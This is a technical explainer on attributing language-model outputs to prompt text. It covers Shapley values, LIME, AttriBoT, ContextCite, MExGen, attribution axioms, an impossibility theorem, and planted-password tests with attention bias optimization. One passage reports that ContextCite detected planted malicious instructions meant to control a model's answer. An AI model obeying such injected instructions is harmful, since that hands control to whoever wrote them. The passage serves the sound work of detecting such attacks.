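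Shapley values solve this problem by also testing each page in the absence of the other. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a common standard for feature attribution. If $F$ is the set of all parts of the input, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

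$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the effect of adding part $i$ to a subset $S$ of the other parts. The fraction weights this effect by the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$ when we add the parts one at a time in a random order. With two pages, the first one added raises $f$ from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each page comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

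The leave-one-out scores correctly show that deleting either page alone won't fix the answer. But two irrelevant pages would get the same scores, so a developer relying on them would look for the cause elsewhere. The Shapley values identify both pages, but they don't show that both need correcting, because two pages also get one half each when the error depends on having both. That could happen if one page gave a 30-day limit for sale items and another wrongly listed the coat as a sale item.

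| | Leave-one-out, each page | Shapley value, each page | Effect of deleting one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | 0 | 1/2 | Error remains |
| Both pages are needed | 1 | 1/2 | Error disappears |

Each method therefore fails to distinguish two situations that the other can. Deleting both pages together would identify the redundant case directly, but the developer would have to suspect that pair first.

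### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one. It makes many copies of the input with random words removed and runs the model on each. Let $z_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is still present in a copy and 0 if it isn't. LIME then looks for the weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - b - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

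The weight $w_i$ is the word's attribution score. $D$ is the distance between a copy and the original, so copies that keep more of the text count more. $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's importance falls as $D$ increases. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can have non-zero weights to keep the explanation short.

In the chatbot example there are four possible copies: both pages, either one alone, or neither. If all four have equal weight, the best fit gives each page a score of 0.5. If the original has weight 1, the copies with one page 0.5 and the empty copy 0.1, each page scores 0.2. As the empty copy's weight shrinks towards 0, so do the scores, and LIME approaches the leave-one-out answer. Whether the pages appear to matter can therefore depend on $\sigma$. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the weighting by judgement, while Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting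 makes the fit return Shapley values. It gives infinite weight to the complete and empty inputs, which forces the fit to be exact at both, so the two pages' scores must add up to 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues used such scores to expose a fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. In one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. However, this classifier ignored word order, so a post with missing words was still an ordinary input. A sentence with random gaps can be out of distribution for a language model, and the model's response to the gaps may affect the scores.

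The scores also vary between runs, since the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty from sampling.

### Counting the runs

Leave-one-out attribution on a 12,000-token agent transcript takes 12,000 runs, each over nearly the whole prompt, so the model processes about 144 million tokens to explain one output token. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples this number.

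Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, and a 12,000-token prompt has $2^{12{,}000}$ subsets. Even a prompt of 30 sentences, scored by sentence, has more than a billion. Researchers estimate Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of orders in which the tokens are added, but each order still takes about as many runs as leave-one-out.

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to score longer pieces of text. If sentences average 25 tokens, leave-one-out on the same prompt takes 480 runs, one per sentence. Paragraphs of 200 tokens reduce this to 60. Scores for longer pieces are less detailed. For example, the score for a sentence that bans commas combines the effect of the ban with the effect of mentioning commas.

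### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts to speed up leave-one-out. The first gives the same results apart from small rounding errors. In a language model, the keys and values at a position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so deleting a passage doesn't change the keys and values that precede it. Storing and reusing them avoids about half of the calculation in theory, and made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast in practice.

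The second shortcut scores paragraphs first, keeps only the highest-scoring ones and then scores their sentences within the shortened prompt. Keeping six of the 60 paragraphs above would take about 0.8 million tokens in total, compared with 5.8 million for scoring all the sentences. The shortcut assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

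That assumption fails when a fact is repeated. If two sentences in one paragraph give the 30-day limit, each scores 0 but the paragraph scores 1. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0, and the first stage may discard them even though they contain the cause of the error. The high correlation suggests that this was uncommon in HotpotQA. It may be more common in agent transcripts, where the same instruction or file can appear many times.

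The third shortcut replaces the model with a smaller one from the same family, which estimates how likely the larger model's answer is with and without each sentence. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. In Liu and colleagues' method, the smaller model can also just select promising sentences, which the larger model then scores. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those that had unusually high scores in the larger model.

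Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and faster than generating the answer. But a smaller model is a risky substitute when the aim is to explain an error. If the large model misreads a sentence that the small one reads correctly, the small model's scores won't show the misreading. The correlations describe HotpotQA answers as a whole, so they don't rule this out. AttriBoT is also designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores, including the zeros for repeated facts.

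### Sparse fits: ContextCite

ContextCite saves runs by deleting many sentences at once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, make random copies of a text in which each sentence has an even chance of staying. For each copy $k$ they record $y_k$, the log-odds that the model would still produce the statement they want to explain. They then fit a linear model with a penalty on large weights:

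$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(y_k - b - w \cdot v_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $v_k$ lists which sentences copy $k$ kept. In one example the text had 98 sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model on only 32 copies. Normally 32 results can't determine 98 weights, but the penalty makes this possible by setting most of the weights to 0, which is reasonable if only a few sentences matter. They found this was often true for summaries and answers to questions. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights and gradient size on three datasets with two models.

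Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish attribution from citation, which looks for text that supports a statement. When a model misreads a sentence, the prompt may contain no support for its claim, in which case a citation method finds nothing. ContextCite can still find the misread sentence, because deleting it makes the claim less likely. In another test, they put malicious instructions into the text to control the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

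Random deletion handles two copies of a fact well. With two outdated help pages, each would score 1/2 before the penalty, the same as its Shapley value. With five, deleting one page matters only when the other four are also missing, which happens 1 time in 16. Each page then scores 1/16, compared with a Shapley value of 1/5, and the penalty may reduce such a small weight to 0.

Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT was as accurate as ContextCite and used far less compute. They measured accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out about the most important passages, so ContextCite scores lower when it credits repeated facts that leave-one-out misses.

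### MExGen and its evaluation

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which also starts with large pieces of text and then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. It can use leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP, the last two being versions of earlier methods that use less computation. C-LIME removes only a few pieces at a time and uses five or ten copies per piece, whereas LIME by default uses thousands even for a short text. L-SHAP estimates a piece's Shapley value only from combinations with its neighbours, so it could miss a fact repeated several pages away.

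To evaluate the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring text first, until a fifth of the tokens were gone, and measured how much the output differed from the original. Higher numbers in the table mean that the output changed more, or changed after fewer deletions. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the datasets and measures of change differ between rows. PartitionSHAP is an existing tool that estimates Shapley values for spans of tokens.

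| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| SQuAD questions, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |

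MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations tested. Its leave-one-out version came close to the two more elaborate versions throughout, so most of the gain over PartitionSHAP doesn't depend on the extra complexity.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked models to rank parts of the text by their importance to the models' own summaries. On XSUM, the ranking by Granite-3.3-8B, a small IBM model, scored 9.5, compared with 18.9 for C-LIME with access to the model's probabilities. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model that they studied only through its text output. Its ranking scored 10.5 against C-LIME's 12.7 on XSUM, and 13.5 against 14.1 on CNN/Daily Mail. The test favours MExGen because both delete text and measure the change in the output, whereas a model asked for a ranking does not see the effects of deletions first.

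In a separate study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries by a small model, DistilBART. Of these, 57% thought that scores based on the similarity of the output text explained the summary better, while 35% favoured scores based on the model's probabilities. The practitioners also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed about equally in the deletion test. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that these are judgements of plausibility. The researchers also chose summaries without obvious errors, so the study can't show whether people would recognise a good explanation of a mistake.

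### What removing a word means

All of these methods compare the prompt with a version that lacks some word, but they make that version in different ways. AttriBoT, ContextCite and MExGen delete the text. Others replace it with a placeholder or another word. This choice can change a score, and even its sign. Suppose the itinerary prompt contains the sentence "Do not use commas", and the comma leads by 1.5 logits. The leads below are invented for illustration.

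| Change to "commas" | Resulting sentence | Comma's new lead | Score for "commas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Do not use | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Placeholder | Do not use ___ | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Another word | Do not use emojis | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| Another word | Do not use punctuation | 1.2 | +0.3 |

These scores are all correct, but they measure different effects. The third compares banning commas with banning something irrelevant, while the last compares it with a broader ban that also covers commas. Deleting the word also breaks the sentence's grammar, so the deletion score combines both effects.

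Likely substitutes keep the text natural. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried having the language model BERT fill the gaps, but saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single substitute by averaging over all of them:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_t q(t)\; p(r \mid x_{i \to t})}$$

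Here $r$ is the response, $x_{i \to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in position $i$, and $q(t)$ is the probability the model assigns to $t$ in that position, given the text on both sides. Lundberg and Lee similarly define missing parts by averaging over what could have been there, but in practice they usually treat the parts as independent.

The average includes the original token as a possible substitute, so the sum can't be smaller than $q(x_i)\,p(r \mid x)$, and the score can't exceed $-\log q(x_i)$. If the rest of the prompt makes a word 90% likely, its score is at most 0.11, however strongly the response depends on it. The two "30"s in the chatbot's prompt are easy to predict from each other, so both would probably score close to 0. The formula also takes a lot of compute, because the sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary.

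### Closed models

Outsiders studying a closed model have to rely on perturbation, and how well it works depends on what the vendor's API returns. Leave-one-out on $\Delta\ell$ requires the probabilities of two specific tokens after each change to the prompt. A list of the few most likely tokens may not be enough, because the original token can drop off the list when the prompt changes. In 2025, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Llama-3 through an API that returned only text, and could not reliably get probabilities from DeepSeek-V3. Shilpika and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally, in contrast to chatbots and vendors' APIs.

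When a model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar the output for a perturbed input is to the original output, and explains that similarity. The resulting scores are a weak substitute for scores based on probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed both kinds for DistilBART's summaries and found a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.58, depending on the similarity measure. For Flan-T5-Large's answers to questions, the correlation was below 0.5 on every measure.

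Similarity is even less suitable for an error as small as a comma. Two itineraries that differ by one comma are almost identical, while a new itinerary may start differently and not contain "golden halls". An outsider could instead generate many replies to each version of the prompt and count how many contain a comma. With 20 replies, an observed rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so this method would detect only large effects. Testing all 480 sentences of the 12,000-token prompt this way would take 9,600 replies.

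## What mathematical results prove about attribution

Two attribution methods can give the same text different scores without either being wrong. When either outdated help page alone was enough to mislead the chatbot, each page had a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/2. Because there are no known correct scores to compare these with, researchers have written down properties that reasonable scores should have, called axioms, and worked out which methods satisfy them.

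### Three axioms

Write $R_i(f)$ for the score that a method gives to part $i$ of the input when it explains the output $f$. Completeness, which integrated gradients has by design, requires the scores to add up to the change in the output from the baseline $x'$:

$$\sum_i R_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores:

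$$R_i(af + bg) = a\,R_i(f) + b\,R_i(g)$$

This axiom matters for contrastive attribution. If "commas" scores 0.9 for the comma's logit and 0.7 for the logit of " and", a linear method must give it 0.2 for the difference between the two logits. Summing the absolute values or squares of a gradient's entries breaks this rule because it discards their signs.

Implementation invariance requires two networks to get the same scores if they compute the same function, however they do it:

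$$f(x) = g(x) \text{ for every } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_i(f) = R_i(g)$$

Sarpong and Commey checked the main methods against these and other axioms:

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its signs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Only for linear models | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
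| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Yes, if its rules conserve relevance | Yes | Depends on the rules |

AttnLRP is complete only approximately, since some relevance disappears at the softmax and in constant terms.

### What the axioms leave open

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula satisfies completeness, linearity and two other axioms. Symmetry requires equal scores for parts that always make the same difference, and the dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for a part that never makes a difference. The proof starts with games that have a value of 1 if every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. In these games, parts outside the group must score 0, and the members must have equal scores that add up to 1. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its scores.

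The proof assumes that the output is known for every subset of the input. For a language model, that output depends on whether the method fills the gaps with reference text or averages over the words that could fill them, given the remaining words. Suppose a model's output depends only on the word "York", and "York" always follows "New" in the data. Let the output be 1 for "New York" and roughly 0 for average text.

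With reference text in the gaps, "New" alone produces 0, so "York" gets the whole score of 1. With averaging, "New" guarantees "York", so "New" alone also produces 1. Each word then gets 1/2, although the model never uses "New". Reference text gives the more sensible answer here, but it requires running the model on "New" followed by some other word, which is out-of-distribution.

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to five choices of this kind:

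- what the output is when a feature is missing
- the reference input
- the path from the reference to the real input
- the distribution of perturbations
- the rule for passing relevance back through the layers

They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices alongside heatmaps. They think a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods rest on the same choices. Disagreement is common. They cite a comparison in which Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

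### Regrouping a product

You et al. show with an example that AttnLRP is not implementation invariant. The function is $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24. One network computes it as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ and another as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. At each multiplication, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors. In the first network, $x_3$ gets 12 and the product $x_1 x_2$ gets 12, which is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. In the second, $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

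| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP on $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Leave-one-out gives every input a score of 24 because setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero. Its scores add up to three times the output, so it fails completeness. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms here.

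Attention contains a similar product. Without the softmax, it multiplies the query, key and value matrices, $QK^\top V$, which can be grouped as $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. You et al. built both versions as small one-layer networks and trained them to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The two networks had the same weights and computed the same function, with about 85% accuracy.

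AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, compared with 1 for leave-one-out and for integrated gradients. AttnLRP also had almost no correlation with leave-one-out, at 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom, but its correlation with leave-one-out was even lower, at −0.37. The negative sign may be partly an artefact of how You et al. rescaled each set of scores to add up to 1. If they divided by the total, a negative total would have reversed the sign of every score in that set.

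Ordinary transformers apply a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. You et al. suspect that standard attention has the same problem in some form, but their example doesn't prove it.

How much the failure matters depends on the kind of faithfulness wanted. The two ways of adding 36 and 59 described earlier compute the same function, so an implementation-invariant method must give them the same scores. Any method whose scores reflect the internal steps must therefore violate the axiom, but violating it does not guarantee that the scores reflect those steps. The equal split is a convention, and nothing about the first network shows that $x_3$ mattered twice as much as $x_1$.

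### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You and colleagues then tested two BERT models that classify film reviews, one on single sentences from the SST dataset and one on full reviews from IMDB. They computed leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time from the model's attention. They also ran a deletion test like that of Achtibat and colleagues, in which higher scores are better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
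|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

The earlier findings that CP-LRP tracks leave-one-out better and that AttnLRP does better on deletion both depend on SST. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out are almost equal, and CP-LRP has the higher deletion score. Even on SST, AttnLRP leads on deletion by only 0.04.

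The results by layer also differ between the datasets. On SST, skipping the softmax in only the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised AttnLRP's correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly higher than skipping it in every layer did. Skipping it in the first six raised the correlation only to 0.29. On IMDB, skipping it in the first nine layers raised the correlation slightly, from 0.25 to 0.30, while skipping it in only the last two lowered it to 0.20. The claim that the softmax rule harms AttnLRP mostly in the middle and later layers is therefore much better supported on SST's short sentences than on IMDB.

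CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out is half as high on full reviews as on single sentences. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features. A reviewer may call a film dull in five places, and leave-one-out misses such repeated evidence, so the low correlation may be due as much to the limitations of leave-one-out as to those of LRP.

Leave-one-out also has lower deletion scores than both versions of LRP on SST, and less than half their scores on IMDB, where You and colleagues deleted text in blocks of 16 tokens. Low agreement with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that a method is unfaithful, especially for long prompts.

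### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what a user can infer about a model from attribution scores alone. They consider questions about small changes to one input feature, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

Let $p_{\text{up}}$ be the probability that the user answers correctly when the output rises with the feature, for whichever such model is hardest to identify. Let $p_{\text{down}}$ be the same for models whose output falls. For any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, the theorem is

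$$p_{\text{up}} + p_{\text{down}} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives a total of 1, and so does always answering "up". The theorem also covers any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as the output responding to the feature and the output ignoring it.

The proof needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. First, the baseline must at least sometimes lie outside the small range of changes that the user cares about, as an input of zeros usually does. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

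The argument changes the model far from the input. If a model depends on a single feature, completeness requires that feature's score to be $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user cares about values between 0.8 and 1.2. In this range, one model outputs $x$, which rises, and another outputs $2 - x$, which falls. Both output 1 at the input.

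If both models also output 1 at the baseline, and straight lines join the pieces, both features score $1 - 1 = 0$, although the models respond in opposite ways to a small change. A model that always outputs 1 gets the same score. Choosing a different output at the baseline would give all three models any other score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues need it only for models without interactions between features.

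The plain gradient distinguishes these three models because their slopes at the input are 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always determine whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of integrated gradients and Shapley values, both of which satisfy its axioms. Sarpong and Commey misleadingly summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does claim that requirements conflict, in that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

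### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem describes a user's worst-case performance over every model that a network could represent, and training may rarely produce models like the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is wider. The first uses models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. For an input of 1 and a range of baselines, the attribution score has the opposite sign from the slope between a quarter and a half of the time.

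They also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

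None of these networks was a language model, so the objection is still partly valid. A trained language model may have regularities that make its attribution scores more informative. But smoothness alone does not guarantee this. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their result still holds when there is a limit on how steeply the models' outputs can change.

Another objection is that the theorem concerns a question that complete methods aren't designed to answer. In the example above, a score of 0 is correct as a comparison between the input and the baseline, because the output is the same at both. Someone debugging a prompt usually wants to know the effect of removing or replacing a whole word, which is closer to this comparison than to a small change in an embedding.

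Prompts have a similar problem, though, because words interact. As in the example of the two help pages, a user cannot determine from Shapley values whether deleting one page would fix the answer.

The theorem does not cover AttnLRP, the method that Tan and colleagues used on benchmark errors. Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as one that depends only on the function a model computes, the input and the baseline, but AttnLRP also depends on how the network computes that function. This difference is not evidence that AttnLRP's scores are more informative.

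Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model enough times to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters, they sample $n$ values within a range $\delta$ and check whether the output ever changes. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$, the probability of finding it is at least

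$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when features vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would take roughly 20,000.

### What theory can settle about one trained model

Some facts about attribution scores hold for any model. For example, integrated gradients must add up to the change in $\Delta\ell$ from the baseline, so a different total means the software used too few integration points.

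Theory can also show when no list of scores could be faithful to every deletion. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure by Yeh and colleagues called infidelity. For deletions, it is the average squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in D} R_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus D})\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of parts deleted. In the chatbot example where either page is enough, deleting one page changes the output by 0 and deleting both changes it by 1. If the three possible deletions are equally likely, the leave-one-out scores of 0 have an infidelity of 1/3 and the Shapley values of 1/2 have an infidelity of 1/6. The best possible scores are 1/3 for each page, with an infidelity of 1/9. If only single deletions count, the leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of 0.

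A score for the pair of pages would capture information that is missing from their separate scores. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which Sarpong and Commey also cover, compares the effect of adding both pages with the sum of their separate effects. It gives the pair −1 when either page alone is enough to cause the error and +1 when both are required. But a 12,000-token prompt has about 72 million pairs of tokens, and a fact that appears three times would require scores for triples.

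No axiom can establish whether a particular trained model resembles the counterexamples. A near-zero score for "commas" in the itinerary prompt is therefore ambiguous until someone reruns Qwen3-0.6B without the comma ban. Even that rerun would not show which steps inside the model produced any effect.

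## Experiments in which the cause is planted

Nobody knows in advance why Qwen3-0.6B wrote its comma, so nobody can mark the attribution scores as right or wrong. Researchers get around this by building cases where they know the cause. They plant a cue in a prompt or in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether an attribution method gives it a high score.

Unlike Yin and Neubig's grammar test, this design checks whether the output depends on the planted cue. If it does, a method that gives the cue a low score has missed a real cause.

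### A password in a long prompt

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the needle-in-a-haystack test, which originally measured whether models can find a fact in a long text. The input starts with a system prompt telling the model to answer briefly from the document. A long stretch of unrelated prose follows, for example about taking earplugs to an island off Maine. Somewhere in this prose is an inserted sentence that gives "Yin" as the password to "the zone of Hagazin". The input ends by asking for the password.

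The invented names stop the model from answering from memory. For the same reason, some prompts in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) include a planted fact that contradicts common knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues first confirm that the model answers "Yin". Each method then scores every input token for its influence on that word, and they rescale the scores to add up to 1. The hit ratio is the share of the total that falls outside the unrelated prose:

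$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of the system prompt, the secret sentence and the question}}{\text{all scores}}$$

The researchers tested seven existing methods on Llama 2-7b. Two use gradients, and a third is attention rollout. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling. TDD converts hidden states into next-word predictions and tracks how each token shifts them. AtMan suppresses the attention paid to a token and measures the effect. AT2 takes a weighted average of attention scores, with weights learned from deletion experiments. The table gives hit ratios in percent, averaged over different positions of the secret sentence. It omits attention rollout, which appears only in a chart, and adds ABO, the researchers' own method.

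| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Size of gradient | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 |
| Gradient × input | 12.20 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 1.68 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 10.83 | 7.29 | 3.37 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 |
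| ABO | 41.75 | 31.72 | 25.54 | 18.83 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution deteriorates sharply beyond about 1,000 tokens. They also claim that existing methods can give over 90% of the total score to irrelevant tokens in 10,000-token prompts. Llama 2 can't take prompts that long, so this figure comes from Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. AT2 was the best existing method on both, with hit ratios of 5.59% and 4.99%.

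The 90% figure is correct but less striking than it sounds, because only 70 to 80 tokens in these prompts count as relevant. At 10,000 tokens, giving every token the same score would put over 99% of the total on the others. Even at 1,000 tokens, the existing methods put at least 78% on irrelevant tokens.

None of the seven methods uses relevance propagation, so the test provides no direct evidence about AttnLRP. It also leaves out integrated gradients, leave-one-out and ContextCite.

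### Attention bias optimization

Attention bias optimization (ABO) grew out of an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues planted three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model favoured whichever came first. When they increased the attention to the second message, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook that of "Yin".

The method adds a number $\alpha_i$ to the raw attention scores of token $i$ before the softmax, using the same number in every layer. It then adjusts these numbers over 50 to 200 steps to minimise

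$$L(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(\text{target}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $p_\alpha$ is the probability of the target token with the altered attention, and $\sigma$ maps each $\alpha_i$ to a value between 0 and 1. The first term rewards changes that make the target more likely. The second penalises raising attention to many tokens at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The final values of $\alpha_i$ are the attribution scores.

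Zhang and colleagues report that ABO improves accuracy by 10 to 30%. In their main results, its hit ratio was 7.5 to 25 percentage points higher than the best existing method's, depending on the model and prompt length. At 10,000 tokens, ABO still gave about 85% of its total score to the unrelated prose.

ABO measures how the output would change if the model paid more attention to a token, which differs from how much the token contributed to the output. The difference matters for errors because a token the model overlooked can have too little influence on the wrong answer, yet extra attention to it can correct that answer. In one example, 20% of a dance class takes contemporary dance, 25% "of the remaining" students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A small DeepSeek model overlooked "remaining" and answered that 55% take hip-hop. After the researchers raised its attention to that word,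 it gave the correct answer, 60%.

The researchers collected 50 maths problems that the model had misread in this way, and report that boosting the overlooked words corrected 45 of them. This is evidence that neglected words caused many of the errors, but it doesn't test ABO's scores, because the researchers picked the words by hand. The count of 45 may be too high, since at least two of the six printed examples still end in a wrong answer. In one, a monthly salary of 600 rises by 60 each year for three years, so the annual salary becomes 9,360, but the model answers 10,541.52 after the correction. In the other, the model answers 605 both before and after the correction, although the numbers in its corrected reasoning add up to 705.

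### What the hit ratio measures

The hit ratio depends on the number of distractors (the tokens of the unrelated prose) as well as on how well a method recognises them. Suppose 60 relevant tokens score 10 each and every distractor scores 0.1, so the ranking is perfect. The hit ratio is then $600/650 = 92\%$ with 500 distractors, but $600/1{,}000 = 60\%$ with 4,000.

The hit ratio also depends on how concentrated the scores are. Squaring every score in the second case raises it from 60% to 99% without changing the ranking. This favours ABO, because its penalty term pushes most scores down.

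The measure is also too lenient because it counts the system prompt as relevant. A method that put its whole score on the first token, a typical attention sink, would get 100% without finding the password.

We can correct for the number of distractors by comparing the average score of a relevant token with that of a distractor. If $h$ is the hit ratio and $u$ is the share of tokens that are relevant, this comparison is

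$$r = \frac{h/(1-h)}{u/(1-u)}$$

In the invented example, $r$ is 100 at both lengths. The hit ratios reported by Zhang and colleagues give these approximate values:

| Method | Llama 2, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2, 4,000 tokens | Mistral, 1,000 tokens | Mistral, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × input | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TDD | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
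| TokenSHAP | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
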